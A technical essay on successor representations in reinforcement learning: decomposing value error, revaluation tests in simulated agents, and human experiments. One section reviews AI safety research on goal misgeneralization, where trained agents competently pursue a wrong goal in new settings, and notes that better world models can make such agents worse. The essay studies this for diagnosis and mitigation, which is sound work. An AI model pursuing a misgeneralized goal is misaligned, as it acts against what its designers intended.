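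Someone who has only the matrix can find the old goal by adding up each row. In a task that never ends, every row totals 10. With the goal in cell 3, the rows for cells 1, 2 and 3 total 2.71, 1.9 and 1, so the totals shrink as the agent gets closer to the goal, where the episode ends.

Formally, this isn't a leak of reward, because the end of an episode is part of the transition model. An experimenter who moves a goal that ends the episode therefore changes both the rewards and the transitions, even if they report changing only the rewards. They can separate the two by letting the agent keep moving after it collects the reward. The seven-state tree avoids the problem because its episodes end at the same four states whatever the rewards are.

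### Features trained on reward

When the agent learns its features φ along with everything else, rewards can determine which differences between states it represents in the first place. Lehnert and colleagues minimise two losses together:

L_R = E[ (φ·w − r)² ] and L_SF = E[ |ψ − y|² ]

where y is the usual target, the current features plus the discounted forecast. If φ is free to change, L_R rewards it for predicting r and for nothing else. A single feature equal to the old reward would bring this loss to zero. In the tree that feature is 0, 10, 20 and 0 at the four end states, so it makes states 4 and 7 look identical. After the second reward change they are worth 30 and 20, but every possible weight still predicts zero for both. The experiments of Lehnert and colleagues do not show this effect, because they gave each state-action pair its own fixed feature.

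Regressing the new rewards on the old features tests how well those features can represent the rewards. A poor policy cannot cause the remaining error, because the regression does not involve a forecast.

Training φ on L_SF alone does not remedy this, as *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) shows. If φ is the same vector c₁ in every state and ψ is the same vector c₂ everywhere, with c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂, the loss is zero even though the features do not distinguish between states. Something has to prevent this collapse, and reward is convenient because it varies between states.

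Their own method uses reward in an indirect way. They fit w to immediate rewards but block this loss from changing φ, because learning deteriorated when they let it. The features and the forecast instead learn from a value loss,

L_ψ = ½ [ R + γ max_a' ψ(s',a')·w − ψ(s,a)·w ]²

This blocks one way the reward can affect φ, but the reward can still affect φ through the target, which contains both the reward and the weights. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) use the same pair of losses in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* for agents whose environments change gradually.

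The gradient of the value loss with respect to ψ(s,a) is a multiple of w, so each correction moves ψ(s,a) only in the direction of w. Errors at right angles to w do not affect the loss. The derivation by Chua and colleagues shows only that this gradient is a projection of the usual one onto w, which does not establish their claim that minimising the loss yields true successor features.

Suppose the agent in the tree keeps a separate ψ for every move, starts them all at zero and trains with fixed weights (0, 10, 20, 0). For the move from 1 to 3, ψ converges to (0, 0.4, 0.8, 0). Multiplying this by w gives the correct value of 20, but the forecast is wrong, because the agent always ends up at state 6 and never at 5. For the move from 1 to 2, ψ converges to (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0). With the rewards of the second change, this gives 8, whereas the training policy would earn 0 on that route. The agent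 therefore can't evaluate even its old policy under new rewards, which is the purpose of successor features.

A network that shares parameters across states, takes w as an input and is trained on several tasks is more constrained than this table. Chua and colleagues trained a non-linear decoder to reconstruct the true SR from the network's successor features in a small grid world. The decoder's errors were low, so the features held a good deal of information about the SR. This doesn't establish that multiplying the features by a new w gives the right values, because that calculation uses no decoder.

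Features trained on values can depend on the old policy as well as the old reward. Lehnert and Littman note that such features need to support predictions for only one policy, whereas features that predict the rewards of any sequence of actions are independent of the policy. But these reward-predictive features can still merge two states that only a new reward would distinguish. Choosing features by hand does not necessarily help. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that predefined reward features can miss important aspects of the environment.

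### Errors that pass into the reward weights

Influence can also run the other way, from a faulty M into w. Russek and colleagues learn the weights by temporal differences:

w(i) ← w(i) + α δ M(s,i), with δ = R + γV(s') − V(s) and V(s) = M(s,:)·w

If M is exact, the weights that satisfy this rule are the rewards. If the agent has a faulty matrix M̂ instead, the rule still looks for weights that produce the right values. When M̂ has an inverse, the result is

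w = M̂^(−1) M^π r

which in general differs from r. The product M̂w is correct, but only because the errors in w compensate for those in M̂.

In the extreme case, the agent has learned nothing about transitions, so M̂ is the identity matrix. The agent then predicts no visits beyond the current state, and the rule becomes ordinary value learning. In the tree, the weights under the training policy become 20, 10, 20, 0, 10, 20 and 0 for states 1 to 7. State 3 carries no reward but has the same weight as state 6, so anyone who read w as a list of goals would conclude that the agent wanted to be in state 3. If M̂ then became exact before w had adjusted, the value of state 1 would be 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 instead of 20.

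Russek and colleagues chose this rule partly because it gives usable values while M is still inaccurate. They report that it performed better in a simulated maze where the agent had no chance to explore before the reward appeared. The rule also matches the standard account of dopamine as a signal of errors in predicting value.

The agent can instead fit the weights to immediate reward, with w(s) ← w(s) + α(r − w(s)) in the simplest case. This rule uses no forecast, so errors in M cannot affect w, and the weight of state 3 stays at zero. Madarasz uses this kind of regression, as do Chua and colleagues. But if the features φ keep changing, weights fitted to earlier versions go out of date. Whichever rule the agent uses, comparing φ·w with the reward at each step shows whether w still describes the rewards.

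### Training without reward

Suppose an agent explores by choosing actions at random, receives no rewards, never reaches a goal that ends the episode, and learns M for its random policy with one entry per state. Then reward cannot influence its choices, updates, features or episode lengths. M still depends on the random policy, which is not directed at any goal.

Random exploration still reaches some states more often than others. If a corridor requires ten correct choices between two actions, and every mistake sends the agent back to the start, a random attempt succeeds on average once in 1,024 times. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of a learned occupancy representation depends on both data coverage and the number of dimensions.

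Agents that must act well on a new reward without further learning usually need more than a forecast of future states under a random policy, and their training often includes greedy updates again. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes how forward-backward methods give each policy a task vector z and choose the action that maximises ψ(s,a,z)·z. Here z replaces w in the greedy rule, but it represents a hypothetical task. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the policy and its successor measure both depend on the same learned forward representation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls this training "pseudo reward-free". The choice of hypothetical tasks still affects ψ, although the agent's past goals cannot.

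An agent with too few features to tell all states apart also needs a way to choose what information to keep. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes VISR, a method that has no access to later rewards and learns features of what the agent can control. These features may omit something the agent cannot control, such as the weather, even if a later reward depends on it.

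## Splitting value error into a world part and a goal part

An agent can misjudge how good a state is even if it knows the transitions and rewards exactly, because the occupancy factor contains a policy as well as world knowledge. A designer looking for the source of the error therefore has to check the policy, in addition to the world knowledge and the goals. Barreto and colleagues say that only the module affected by a change needs relearning, which suggests a cleaner split, with only world knowledge in the occupancy factor and only goals in the reward weights.

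### A third source of error

Write M̂ and ŵ for the matrix and the reward weights that the agent has learned, so that its value estimate is M̂ŵ. Let r be the true current rewards and π the policy whose visits M̂ forecasts. Start from the error V* − M̂ŵ, subtract and add V^π = M^π r, then do the same with M̂r:

V* − M̂ŵ = (V* − V^π) + (M^π − M̂)r + M̂(r − ŵ)

The first term is the policy gap, the value lost because π is no longer the best policy. The second is the world error for π, which is zero if the agent correctly predicts where π leads. The third is the goal error, in which each state's reward error is weighted by how many visits the agent expects to make to that state. The identity is exact for any M̂ and ŵ.

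After the first reward change, state 4 is worth 40 and state 5 is worth 10, so the true value of state 2 is 40. Suppose the agent has the exact training matrix and the new rewards, and stores P exactly, as SR-MB does. The training policy goes from state 2 to state 5, so V^π and the agent's estimate for state 2 are both 10. The policy gap is therefore 30, and the other two terms are zero.

Now suppose the designer leaves out V^π and compares M̂ directly with the optimal policy's matrix:

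V* − M̂ŵ = (M^(π*) − M̂)r + M̂(r − ŵ)

This algebra is also correct. But row 2 of M^(π*) has a one at state 4 where M̂ has a one at state 5, so the first term is 40 − 10 = 30. A designer who takes that term to measure ignorance of the world might make the agent explore paths it already knows.

The optimal policy's matrix may not be unique. After the second reward change, states 6 and 7 are both worth 20, so either choice at state 3 is optimal. M̂ may appear to have a wrong entry there, depending on which optimal policy the designer picks, but the value is 20 either way. A grid world usually has many equally short paths, so *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* measures the error of learned successor features by its effect on values.

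### How a new policy resembles a new environment

Let M_1 and M_2 be the occupancy matrices for two one-step matrices T_1 and T_2. Their inverses are I − γT_1 and I − γT_2, so M_2^(−1) − M_1^(−1) = γ(T_1 − T_2). Multiplying by M_1 on the left and M_2 on the right gives

M_1 − M_2 = γM_1(T_1 − T_2)M_2

On the right-hand side, M_1 counts how often the agent reaches a state where its next step has changed, and M_2 gives the visits that follow from the new and the old next states. Policies and transition models appear only inside T_1 and T_2, whose difference is

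T_1(s,s') − T_2(s,s') = Σ_a [π_1(a|s) − π_2(a|s)] P_1(s'|s,a) + Σ_a π_2(a|s) [P_1(s'|s,a) − P_2(s'|s,a)]

The first sum comes from changed choices and the second from a changed environment. The occupancy matrix depends only on their total. In the tree, row 2 of T_1 − T_2 is +1 at state 4 and −1 at state 5 if the agent switches its choice. The row is the same if the agent repeats its old action but the path now leads to state 4.

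*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the matrix identity to bound the effect of a new policy in a fixed environment. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the identity's counterpart for new transitions under a fixed policy, and covers policy mismatch in a separate lemma.

*Shift Before You Learn* (2025) notes, in a proof about successor measures, that M_1 and M_2 can also be swapped on the right-hand side. Swapping them keeps the total the same but changes how much each state contributes, so there is no unique way to divide the loss among the changed choices. After the first reward change, the best policy earns 20 more from state 1 than the training policy does. With the best policy's matrix on the left, the changed choice at state 1 contributes −10 and the changed choice at state 2 contributes +30. With the training policy's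 matrix on the left, the whole 20 comes from state 1, because the training policy never gets from there to state 2.

Training losses can mislead in the same way. Lehnert and colleagues moved a goal around the four corners of a 10 by 10 grid while keeping the rules of movement fixed. The loss for the successor features swung between very low and very high values throughout, which they attribute to the changing policy. Episodes ended at the goal, so some of the swing may also come from changes in where the forecasts stopped. Someone who read this loss as surprise about the world would have wrongly concluded that the rules of movement kept changing.

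A standard result called the simulation lemma does separate world error from goal error, but only for one policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as comparing the value of a single policy under two decision processes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learned model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its transition probabilities from any state are off by at most ε_T in total. Then, in the form that *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) sets out to improve, the policy's value is off by at most

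ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

or 10ε_R + 45ε_T when γ is 0.9. For the agent at state 2 both errors are zero, so the lemma guarantees that it values the training policy correctly, which it does. The missing 30 is outside the lemma's scope.

### Three agents on the same route

After the first reward change, at least three different agents would still go from state 1 to state 6.

One agent knows every path but has an outdated reward function, in which state 4 is still worth 0. When it replans from this information, it computes 1 → 3 → 6 as the best route.

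Another has an old policy. It knows the paths and the new rewards, but multiplies the rewards by its training matrix.

The last agent has a false belief about the world. It knows that state 4 is worth 40 but believes that the path there is blocked and that trying it would lead to state 5. It also replans, and correctly concludes that state 6 would be the best state it could reach if this were true.

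All three use the same matrix M̂ and value state 1 at 20 and state 2 at 10. For each of them, the three-term identity at state 2 gives a policy gap of 30 and zero for the other two terms. The wrong reward and the wrong belief both concern state 4, which the policy never visits, so neither affects the policy's value. A policy gap can therefore occur with a mistake about the goal, a mistake about the world, or no mistake about either.

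The agents differ in how they value moves they don't make. The identity holds for action values as well, with H in place of M, and applying it to the move from 2 to 4 separates the three:

| Agent | Estimate for 1 → 2 | Estimate for 2 → 4 | True value of 2 → 4 | Error at 2 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 10 | 0 | 40 | Goal error of 40 |
| Old policy | 10 | 40 | 40 | None |
| False belief | 10 | 10 | 40 | World error of 30 |

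An experimenter who cannot look inside the agents can tell them apart by changing the situation. When all three start at state 2, the agent with the old policy goes to state 4 and the other two go to state 5. If the experimenter then shows those two a new passage from state 1 directly to state 4, the agent with the false belief takes it and the agent with the old reward does not.

Correcting one fault may not change an agent's behavior if the agent also has another fault. Telling the first agent about the reward at state 4 fixes its route only because it replans. If it had also relied on its training matrix, the correction would have made it equivalent to the agent with the old policy, and it would have kept going to state 6.

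Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using a language model in a text-based grid world. They distinguish the agent's belief about its current state, its preferences, and the mechanism that turns both into an action, and point out that failures in any of these can look alike. They estimated beliefs from the model's internal activations and preferences from its actions, and measured how much less value each action had than the best action under the estimated belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but went that way anyway.

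That failure seems to be about neither the world nor the goal. But the preference estimates are weak. With four actions to choose from, they predicted held-out actions 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, so some of the measured loss may reflect a poor fit. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

### When the errors multiply

If the forecast and the rewards are both wrong, part of the error belongs to neither alone. Write ΔM = M^π − M̂ and Δw = r − ŵ. Then

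M^π r − M̂ŵ = ΔM ŵ + M̂ Δw + ΔM Δw

The last term, the cross term, is non-zero only if the agent misjudges both how often it will visit a state and what that state is worth. The three-term identity includes it in the world error, because it multiplies ΔM by the true rewards. Subtracting in the other order is equally valid and gives ΔM ŵ + M^π Δw, which includes the cross term in the goal error.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent has already switched to the best policy after the first reward change, so there is no policy gap, but it is still learning. At state 2 it expects to end up at state 4 half the time and at state 5 half the time, and it thinks state 4 is worth 20. It estimates the value of state 2 as 15, but the true value is 40, so the error is 25. The order used in the identity gives a world error of 15 and a goal error of 10, while the other order gives 5 and 20. Ignorance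 of the world therefore accounts for either 60% or 20% of the error, and the cross term of 10 is the whole difference. Averaging the two orders gives 10 and 15, but this is also a convention. Reporting the cross term separately is more informative.

The world and goal errors can also cancel. In the extreme case of faulty weights described earlier, the agent's matrix is the identity and its weights are the state values. It estimates the value of state 1 correctly in training because its world error of +20 there offsets its goal error of −20. An accurate value is therefore no evidence that either factor is accurate.

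Squaring the error introduces its own cross term. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the error in state values into an error in action values and a mismatch between the learned and the optimal choices. For the method with the largest error, the mean squared total was 83.38, while the two parts were 82.74 and 0.016. The remaining 0.6 or so is the cross term. The mismatch part covers only the choice at the current state. If the learned action values assumed outdated choices at later states, the resulting loss would count as action-value error.

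### Measuring the three terms

Before measuring anything, the experimenter must determine which policy M̂ describes. If the agent's policy changed during learning, M̂ mixes predictions for several policies and may match none of them. If the agent used greedy updates, the relevant policy is the greedy one for the weights in those updates, which may differ from the policy the agent follows.

To measure the world error, the experimenter freezes π, starts the agent in each state many times, and averages the discounted visit counts. The difference between these averages and M̂, multiplied by r, is the world error. The runs must use the real environment or an exact simulator, because the agent's own learned model could share M̂'s mistakes. The experimenter must also be able to put the agent in any chosen state, which is easy in a grid world and often impossible with a robot or an animal. Longer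 horizons require longer runs. In a task that never ends, capturing more than 99% of the discounted visits takes 44 steps per run when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99.

To measure the goal error, the experimenter compares ŵ (or φ·ŵ, if the agent uses features) with the actual rewards. The agent's ordinary experience contains no rewards from states that π avoids, so someone has to visit state 4 to observe the reward there. This comparison is infeasible if nobody can observe the reward, or if the agent is a single network with no separate ŵ to inspect.

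The policy gap is the difference between V* and V^π. The runs used for the world error already give V^π, but finding V* requires solving the whole task. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* did this in a four-room grid with 104 states, which is small enough to compute every error term exactly. In a large environment, the best substitute for V* is usually the value of the best known policy, which gives only a lower bound on the gap.

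The four-rooms experiment also shows that the same difficulty can count as a different type of error in different methods. As the test task moved further from the training tasks, a method that stores a separate forecast for each policy showed more "inference error", the error from failing to find a suitable policy. Methods that take the task as an input either have no inference error term or don't register the shift in it, and they showed more approximation error instead. Comparing error shares across methods can therefore mislead even if every number is exact.

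To distinguish agents like the three in the tree, the experimenter has to repeat the comparisons with forced first actions, including ones that π never takes.

In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why a successor-feature method that works well on compact state descriptions does badly on images. In a task where a simulated walker has to stand, they correlated predicted rewards and predicted values with the returns of trajectories of varying quality. The image-based agent's reward predictions tracked returns well, but its value predictions tracked them less well. They concluded that poor image representations mainly damage the successor measure.

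The result makes a large reward error unlikely. But a weak correlation between predicted values and returns could come from a bad forecast for the agent's policy, or from a good forecast for a bad policy. Replacing the image encoder with a better one improved both the correlation and the returns, which supports their view that the representation was at fault. However, the encoder feeds both the policy and the forecast, so the improvement doesn't separate the two explanations. Comparing the learned successor features with runs of the same policy would separate them.

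Even exact shares of value error do not measure how much each fault harms the agent's decisions. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a small grid in which both the cost of a step and the chance of slipping sideways could vary. An agent trained on varied slipping but a fixed step cost had the largest average value error of the four they tested, 0.263, but it chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, second only to the full method's 93.6%. An agent trained on varied step costs but fixed slipping had a smaller value error, 0.186, but chose the optimal action in only 86.8% of states. Errors affect behaviour only when they change which action has the highest estimated value. In the tree, if state 6 were worth 50, undervaluing state 2 by 30 would not change the choice at state 1.

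### Goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers use a similar split to describe how trained agents fail in new settings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish agents that become incompetent from agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. They roughly equate capabilities with understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals with understanding its reward function. In one experiment, they trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

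Their formal test estimates whether an agent's path more likely came from optimising a reward or from following a fixed policy without a goal. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed when the path led to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 when the path got stuck. The test uses only the paths, so it cannot distinguish the three agents in the tree, which all travel efficiently to an old reward site. Only one of them has the wrong reward for state 4, and one of the others has a wrong belief about the world.

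Running skilfully through unfamiliar levels shows that something generalised, but it may have been the policy, and a policy that avoids obstacles need not contain a transition model that the agent could use to reach a different goal. Langosco and colleagues also found that one network chose actions that were inconsistent with the values another network estimated. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have given a different answer from inferring it from its behaviour.

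*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting. This rules out the agent that thinks the way to state 4 is closed, at least until someone corrects that belief. The agent with the old policy arguably still qualifies even though its reward weights are correct, because it knows the paths and could find the route to state 4 by planning.

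The right fix depends on the source of the error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a better transition model could make things worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. For the agent with the old policy, improving either model would change nothing.

More recent work also blurs the two categories. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the split sensible as a description of behaviour, but argues that correcting an agent's false beliefs about which targets it can reach reduces both kinds of failure, since the agent then chooses better targets and judges better how to reach them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) skips the diagnosis and trains agents to keep their worst-case regret low. Regret is the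 shortfall from the best achievable return, which is the policy gap at the start of an episode. In grid worlds this made agents more robust than standard training did, though the training methods did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then, in most cases, retrained them to seek another. They inferred preferences from which of two objects an agent reached first, using 276 pairs. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. The mazes were new each time, so memorised routes cannot explain this. But these agents were single networks without separate reward weights, so the old preference could reflect something like a reward estimate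 or only a habit of approaching certain objects. An agent with an explicit ŵ could be tested directly by retraining it and checking whether ŵ still assigns reward to the first object.

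## What happens when rewards change: simulated agents, people and animals

Revaluation is a procedure for testing, from behavior alone, whether an agent's choices depend on an outdated policy. The agent first learns a task. The experimenter then changes something far from the starting point and lets the agent learn about the change by starting it at or near the altered place. Finally, the agent returns to the original start and chooses. Because it has never travelled from there through the change, it can choose well only by combining the new information with what it had already stored.

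### Three changes to the same tree

In the seven-state tree, each of the changes below makes 1 → 2 the best first move. The estimates come from an agent that knows the current rewards but still uses the successor features it learned in training for its two moves from state 1.

| Test | Change after training | True values of 1 → 2 and 1 → 3 | Agent's estimates | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
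| Reward revaluation | State 5 rises from 10 to 40 | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 | Right |
| Transition revaluation | States 5 and 6 swap places | 20 and 10 | 10 and 20 | Wrong |
| Policy revaluation | State 4 rises from 0 to 40 | 40 and 20 | 10 and 20 | Wrong |

The agent passes reward revaluation because it already expected to go from state 2 to state 5, and only the worth of state 5 has changed. It fails transition revaluation because its forecast describes the old paths. In policy revaluation, which is the first reward change from the earlier sections, the forecast is still based on the old choice at state 2.

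An agent that plans from P and the current rewards passes all three tests, and one that stores only values fails all three. Passing only reward revaluation therefore indicates an SR learned under the training policy. Policy revaluation matters most for the separation claim because it changes only the rewards.

### Moving the goal around a grid

Engineers more often ask how quickly an agent recovers after a change than whether its first choice is right. Lehnert and colleagues compared a successor-feature agent with fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values directly, in their 10 by 10 grid. Entering the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The discount factor γ was 0.9, and the agent slipped sideways on 5% of its moves.

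In the easier version, the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, cycling through three positions. After each move, the successor-feature agent reset its reward weights to zero and kept its forecast, while the other agent kept its action values. The successor-feature agent learned the first task more slowly, but each later move set it back much less. It also recovered faster than a copy that discarded its forecast after every move, so keeping the old forecast helped. The best routes before and after a one-cell move are nearly the same, so this is a mild test of policy dependence.

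The harder version rotated the goal through all four corners, changing every 100 episodes, with the start always in the opposite corner. The shortest route between opposite corners takes 18 steps. Averaged over all episodes, the successor-feature agent needed 34.5 steps and fitted Q-iteration 99.5. Both agents went back to exploring at random whenever the goal moved, and then explored less with each episode according to

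ε_t = 0.9 × 0.95^t + 0.1

where ε_t is the probability of a random action in episode t after the move. It takes 30 episodes for ε_t to fall below 0.3. During that time the agent can find the new goal and replace much of its old forecast, so the good average is evidence for successor features combined with a fresh round of exploration.

With ε fixed at 0.3, the successor-feature agent learned the first goal but reached the limit on episode length when the goal moved to another corner. When a goal like the first one returned, the agent solved the task easily with its old weights. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the representation did not transfer at all in this setting. But they also report that the agent retained the first reward function, so its reward weights were out of date as well as its forecast. The episode limit was also lower (200 steps instead of 4,000), which left less time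 to find the new goal by chance. The forecast alone therefore can't explain the failure. An agent with a separate map for each goal, as Madarasz proposes, could have kept the first map and used another for the new goal.

Their counterexample isolates the forecast better. It uses two small decision processes with the same states, actions (a and b) and deterministic transitions, which differ only in the rewards for two transitions. The best policy in one is to choose a everywhere, and in the other it is to choose b at the second state and a everywhere else. The best action at the first state is a in both, but the successor features of that state differ because they depend on what the agent does at the second. Exploration and accurate reward learning cannot remove this difference. Lehnert and colleagues infer that, in a new task, old successor features can only be a starting point for finding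 the best policy.

### SR-TD, SR-MB and SR-Dyna

Russek and colleagues tested which kinds of revaluation tasks an agent can solve, depending on how it builds its SR. They simulated each algorithm 500 times per task in 10 by 10 mazes, with γ = 0.95, and checked whether an agent following the median values would take the best route on the first attempt.

In the latent learning task, a reward revaluation, the agent wandered through the maze for 25,000 steps without reward. A reward of 10 then appeared at one location, and the agent learned about it by starting there 20 times. In the detour task, a transition revaluation, the agent first explored and then made five trips from the start to a reward. A wall then blocked its route, which it discovered by starting next to the wall and trying to pass 40 times. For policy revaluation, the agent completed the latent learning task and made 20 more trips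 to the same reward from two starting points. A reward of 20 then appeared in a corner away from its usual routes, and the agent learned about it by starting there.

SR-TD, the original method, learns M directly by temporal differences. It passed the latent learning test because wandering had given it the SR for a roughly random policy. Under that policy, places closer to the reward generally have higher values, so the agent could reach the reward by moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. It failed the detour test because bumping into the wall changed only the row of M for the adjacent cell. The rows for cells further back still predicted visits beyond the wall, and the agent would have had to walk the whole route again to correct them.

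SR-MB, described earlier, recomputes M from P and the agent's past policy before every choice. It passed the detour but failed policy revaluation. Each time the agent visits a state, it updates its stored policy by moving the probability of the action it takes a tenth of the way towards 1 and reducing the probabilities of the others by a tenth. An action that starts at 0.25 and isn't chosen on 20 visits in a row falls to 0.25 × 0.9^20, or about 0.03. If reaching the new reward takes three such actions in succession, the stored policy gives that route a probability of about 0.00003, so a reward of 20 adds less than 0.001 to the value of the starting point. Recomputing M exactly doesn't help, because M = (I − γT^π)^(−1) and T^π already includes the old choices.

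The detour is easier for SR-MB partly because the agent had made only five rewarded trips before the wall was added. By the same rule, an action it passed over on every trip would still have a probability of about 0.15. SR-MB also drops the blocked action and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions. After much longer training on one route, the stored policy might give the alternatives too little probability for this to work.

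SR-Dyna stores a state-action matrix H along with a memory of individual moves. Between choices it replays moves from memory in random order and updates H with the greedy rule, so each forecast assumes the best next action under the current reward weights. After the first reward change in the tree, the best action at state 2 is the move to state 4. Replaying the move from 1 to 2 therefore shifts its forecast from state 5 towards state 4. With the learning rate of 0.3 that Russek and colleagues used, the value of 1 → 2 after n replays is

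40 − 30 × 0.7^n

One replay raises it from 10 to 19, just short of the 20 available through state 3. A second raises it to 25.3, and the agent switches to the right route.

A maze needs many more replays, because a correction moves back only one step at a time. Replaying a move helps only after the forecast for the next state has improved, and random replay often replays a move too early. The 10 by 10 maze has at most 400 state-action pairs, so 10,000 random replays cover each pair at least 25 times on average. With that many replays, SR-Dyna passed all three tasks, including policy revaluation. With 10, it passed only latent learning. For comparison, Russek and colleagues simulated Dyna-Q, which uses replayed moves to update action values without an SR.

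| Algorithm | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TD | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SR-MB | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, 10 replays | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replays | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dyna-Q, 10 replays | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replays | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The simulated agents' failures result from their designs. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of parameter settings and found none that let an agent pass a test it had failed, though some made agents fail tests they had passed.

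As with any greedy update, the repaired forecast is specific to the new goal, and the agent cannot use replay to learn about moves it has never tried.

### How people respond

Russek and colleagues also report that people adjust less well to transition and policy revaluation than to reward revaluation. The evidence comes from two experiments that members of the same group published in 2017.

In one experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. They watched two three-picture chains, each ending in a reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the last two pictures of each chain, after either the rewards or the links between the pictures had swapped. When asked about the starting pictures again, they changed their preference more after a reward swap than after a link swap (t(57) = 2.89, a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations). But they also changed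 it far more after a link swap than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, about 1.19 standard deviations). Someone who used only an SR would have changed it no more after a link swap than in the control games.

Nobody in that experiment chose a route, so there was no policy that could go out of date. The other experiment, run online, added choices. Of its 115 participants, 88 learned the task well enough to be included in the analysis. They moved through a castle by choosing one of two rooms and then an end room with a reward. They then encountered a change in the later rooms only, and afterwards made a single choice from the starting point.

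Their odds of switching to the better first move were 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Compared with the control condition, the odds were 22 times as high after reward revaluation, 12 times after policy revaluation and 10 times after transition revaluation. These results count against both a pure planner, which would do equally well on all three, and a pure SR agent, which would do no better on policy or transition revaluation than in the control condition. A model that mixed the choices of an SR agent and a planner fitted the results, but SR-Dyna with limited replay could plausibly produce a similar pattern.

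Policy revaluation also helped test whether people might do worse on transition revaluation simply because they learn about new links more slowly than about new rewards. Even a planner that learned this way would do worse on transition revaluation, but it should find policy revaluation as easy as reward revaluation, because both involve only new rewards. People found policy revaluation harder. The estimated odds ratio between policy and transition revaluation is 1.15, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8, so one could have been noticeably easier than the other.

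Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They extended the castle task to ten states and tested 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at levels that put their health at risk. Participants looked for drinks in a virtual bar or for cash in a virtual apartment. In each condition, they had 24 trials to learn the best of four paths, and had to take each path once in the first four trials. Nine trials that started in later states then introduced the change, followed by five test trials from the original start.

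Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, policy revaluation was about as easy as reward revaluation (p = 0.19 for the difference). Both were much easier than transition revaluation, after which people changed their path hardly more often than in the control condition. The estimated odds of success were 765 times as high for policy revaluation as for transition revaluation. The ratio is this large because people so rarely passed transition revaluation, and its exact size isn't very meaningful. Among all 520 people, the ratio was about 20, and policy and reward revaluation again did not differ significantly.

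An SR learned under the training policy should have failed policy revaluation, but people passed. Musial and colleagues found that people took the worst path on only about 1% of learning trials, so it is unlikely that they passed because frequent experience had put that path into their forecasts. Musial and colleagues think people more likely used an SR for a random policy, perhaps one that records only the rewarded or otherwise important states. The four forced trials gave every path equal weight, and people may have built their forecast then and kept it.

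The tree shows why such a forecast can pass. Under a random policy, the move from 1 to 2 leads to states 4 and 5 half the time each, and the move from 1 to 3 leads equally often to states 6 and 7. With the training rewards, the move to 2 is worth 5 and the move to 3 is worth 10, so the agent correctly goes to state 3. When the reward at state 4 rises to 40, the move to 2 becomes worth 25, and the agent correctly switches to it. The forecast still depends on a policy, but the old rewards did not shape that policy. Because the forecast averages good options with bad ones, the agent's first move is not always the best.

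A planner that learns new rewards quickly and new links slowly would produce the same pattern, and Musial and colleagues say they can't rule this out. People did badly on policy revaluation in the castle experiment, which seemed to exclude such a planner, but they did well in this study. The reduced random-policy SR fitted the low-risk drinkers' choices somewhat better than the planner did (an average score of 141 against 148, where lower is better). In the full sample, with some model-free learning added to both models, the scores were 126 and 131.

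Musial and colleagues also point to response times. Low-risk drinkers in the apartment task took an average of 529 milliseconds to choose after a transition change, 576 after a reward change and 596 after a policy change. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner would have to work through the new links, so it should not be fastest after a transition change. But people mostly repeated their practised choice after a transition change, and repeating a choice may be quicker than switching. In the 2017 picture experiment, people were slower after link swaps than after reward swaps, which fits with the finding that many of them took the new links into account.

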